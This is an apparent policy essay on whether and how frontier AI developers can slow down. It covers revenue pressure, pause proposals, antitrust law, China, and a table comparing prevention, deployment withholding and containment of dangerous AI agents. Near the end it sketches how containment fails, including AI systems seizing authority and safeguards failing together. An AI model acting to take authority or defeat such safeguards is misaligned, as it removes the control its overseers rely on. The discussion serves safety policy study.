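A company that slows down risks losing a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet its commitments only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors supply the difference.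 Delaying a new model wouldn't stop sales of the existing ones, but customers might move to a competitor with a better model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei's motives are a good reason to have somebody else set the pace, though they don't affect whether he is right about the danger.

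AI companies have been reluctant to wait for each other. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and none did. But by July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI paused some of its training the following month, Anthropic still carried on.

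### How long can a leader wait?

A developer with a lead can wait for a while without being overtaken. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe, but that evenly matched countries would have no good options. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, puts the American lead over the closest rival at four to eight months. It thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the most advanced American systems stopped improving. Open models are also only months behind the best closed ones.

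In the simple model, a year's delay is far too short to reduce a 5 per cent risk to 0.1 per cent. If r is 0.3, a year lowers the risk only to 3.7 per cent, and reaching 0.1 per cent takes about 13 years. If r is 1, a year lowers it to 1.8 per cent, and reaching 0.1 per cent takes about four years. How much a leader acting alone can reduce the risk therefore depends mainly on how productive safety research is.

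Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about misaligned agents from models that weak, whereas today's models offer plenty to study. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement.

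In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows how much depends on this unknown rate. He considers a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to roughly 1 per cent and reach every level of capability no more than a year late. Without new safety research, the risk from its most advanced model would be about 57 times the limit, so the company must halve that risk nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if it devoted all its computing to safety, and the schedule allows 30 (18 months of development at full speed plus the year of delay). But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both requirements.

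One of Gan's plans begins with safety research alone and then repeats the original development schedule. Because the company's computing power quadruples in a year, starting a year late lets it keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. However, customers get nothing for the first two years. These percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, and the 75 per cent figure is far from a consensus.

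Gan also separates two dangers that the simple model combines. "Step hazard" comes from building a more capable system, and a pause stops it. "State hazard" comes from running the systems that already exist, and continues during a pause. Slowing down without stopping leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard, so it reduces the total danger only if people use the time to improve their protection.

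Companies have adopted only short delays so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it in place throughout. Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued. His estimates are very uncertain, but these measures clearly don't add up to a year or two.

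### May competitors agree to wait?

A shared slowdown might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without doing so. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A company may lawfully pause alone, but this mostly changes which company is ahead.

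Safety may not be a legal defence for an AI pause that restricts competition. In 1978, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court refused to accept this as a reason to restrict competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat a closely monitored AI pause more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

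Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem in his September essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals.

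Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement from July. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Their lawyer warns that AI could "kill us all", and thinks it will if private agreements between profit-making companies control safety.

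To win, the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and publicly approving a competitor's essay may not be enough. OpenAI's pause in August, while Anthropic continued, suggests that the companies weren't coordinating then. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because it shows how quickly a public discussion of safety can lead to a claim for damages.

The government has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*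 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also treats the request as a ruse. By contrast, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on whether safety agreements need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" saying whether it expects to challenge a planned arrangement. One expert said the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to balance safety against competition. Another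 wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead.

Guidance would probably help less than these answers imply. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but, as Felstead notes, state attorneys general needn't follow their example, and customers can bring their own cases, as they did in the September lawsuit. A law that required every developer to stop at a specified threshold would be much safer for the companies, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. The capability limit that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would likewise be much safer as a law than as a private agreement, which would be legally risky.

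The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, and Amodei proposes a law in his second essay. The main obstacle is political. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

### Will China wait?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the chip export controls that help preserve America's lead. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that America is serious about an agreement. Under his plan, if China still seemed determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

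Both plans depend on how the Chinese government would respond, and there is little evidence about that. The clearest step so far is the White House's move to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would help officials handle an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. An agreement to set such limits would need inspections, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

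Lifland's plan limits the loss if China refuses, because America could resume before its lead ran out. But the lead would be shorter by then, leaving less time for safety work when the systems were more dangerous. Amodei's plan keeps more of the lead but makes a long delay unlikely, so it depends on safety research producing results quickly.

### Comparing the three responses

| | Staying out of the vulnerable state | Withholding deployment | Containment |
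|---|---|---|---|
| What must people know in advance? | Roughly which combinations of capability, access and authority are dangerous | Whether the evidence for a particular system is good enough | Whether the safeguards work, and whether they fail together |
| What do they give up? | The benefits of giving capable systems authority, for as long as the limits last | The benefits of one system until it is approved | Money, computing and some speed; they also accept a remaining risk |
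| Who must cooperate? | Governments, probably several of them | One company at first; its competitors too if the delay is long | Everyone who runs a dangerous system |
| How does it fail? | People grant too much authority, or a system takes it | A dangerous system passes review, does harm inside the company, or comes from a rival | One cause defeats several safeguards, or people stop maintaining them |
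| Can people undo a failure? | Often, if they withdraw the authority before a fault occurs | Usually, if they notice in time and the weights are private | After a bounded loss of control, at great cost; after a strict one, no |

A government could apply all three to the same grid. It could restrict most agents to giving advice, forbid any agent to switch power stations until its owner had presented an adequate safety case, and require safeguards around the agents that passed review. An agent would then do serious harm only if the review and the safeguards both failed, though a single mistaken belief about the agent could cause both to fail.

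Good safeguards can replace some of the waiting. In the simple model without rivals, safeguards that prevented two in three disasters would immediately cut the risk from 5 to about 1.7 per cent, the same reduction as 3.7 years of research. The country should be willing to pay up to about $1.8 billion for them, the cost of waiting that long. But if it overestimated the safeguards, it would release the agents too early, so the money is well spent only if drills show that the safeguards work.

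The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom would save most of the delay until the most capable system exists, whereas Lifland would pause now. Gan finds that later research may be more productive, but that a late pause can't undo risks a company has already taken. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to stop at least briefly before each large increase in capability, because developers had weak safeguards around models that could already attack outsiders. Developers should also have their safeguards ready before training ends, since even a model they don't release needs them.

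The three responses compete for some of the same resources. Few specialists can review a safety case, and a company often needs the same people to design its safeguards and run its tests. Computing used to monitor agents isn't available for safety research, and a company that withholds its best model has less income to pay for either. If a country uses months of its lead to delay today's models, it will have fewer left to delay more dangerous ones.

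Spending on containment can also make it harder to return to prevention. A utility that has paid for monitors and automatic limits will want to use the agent as much as possible. It may stop paying for night operators, whom it would need if it limited the agent to giving advice again.
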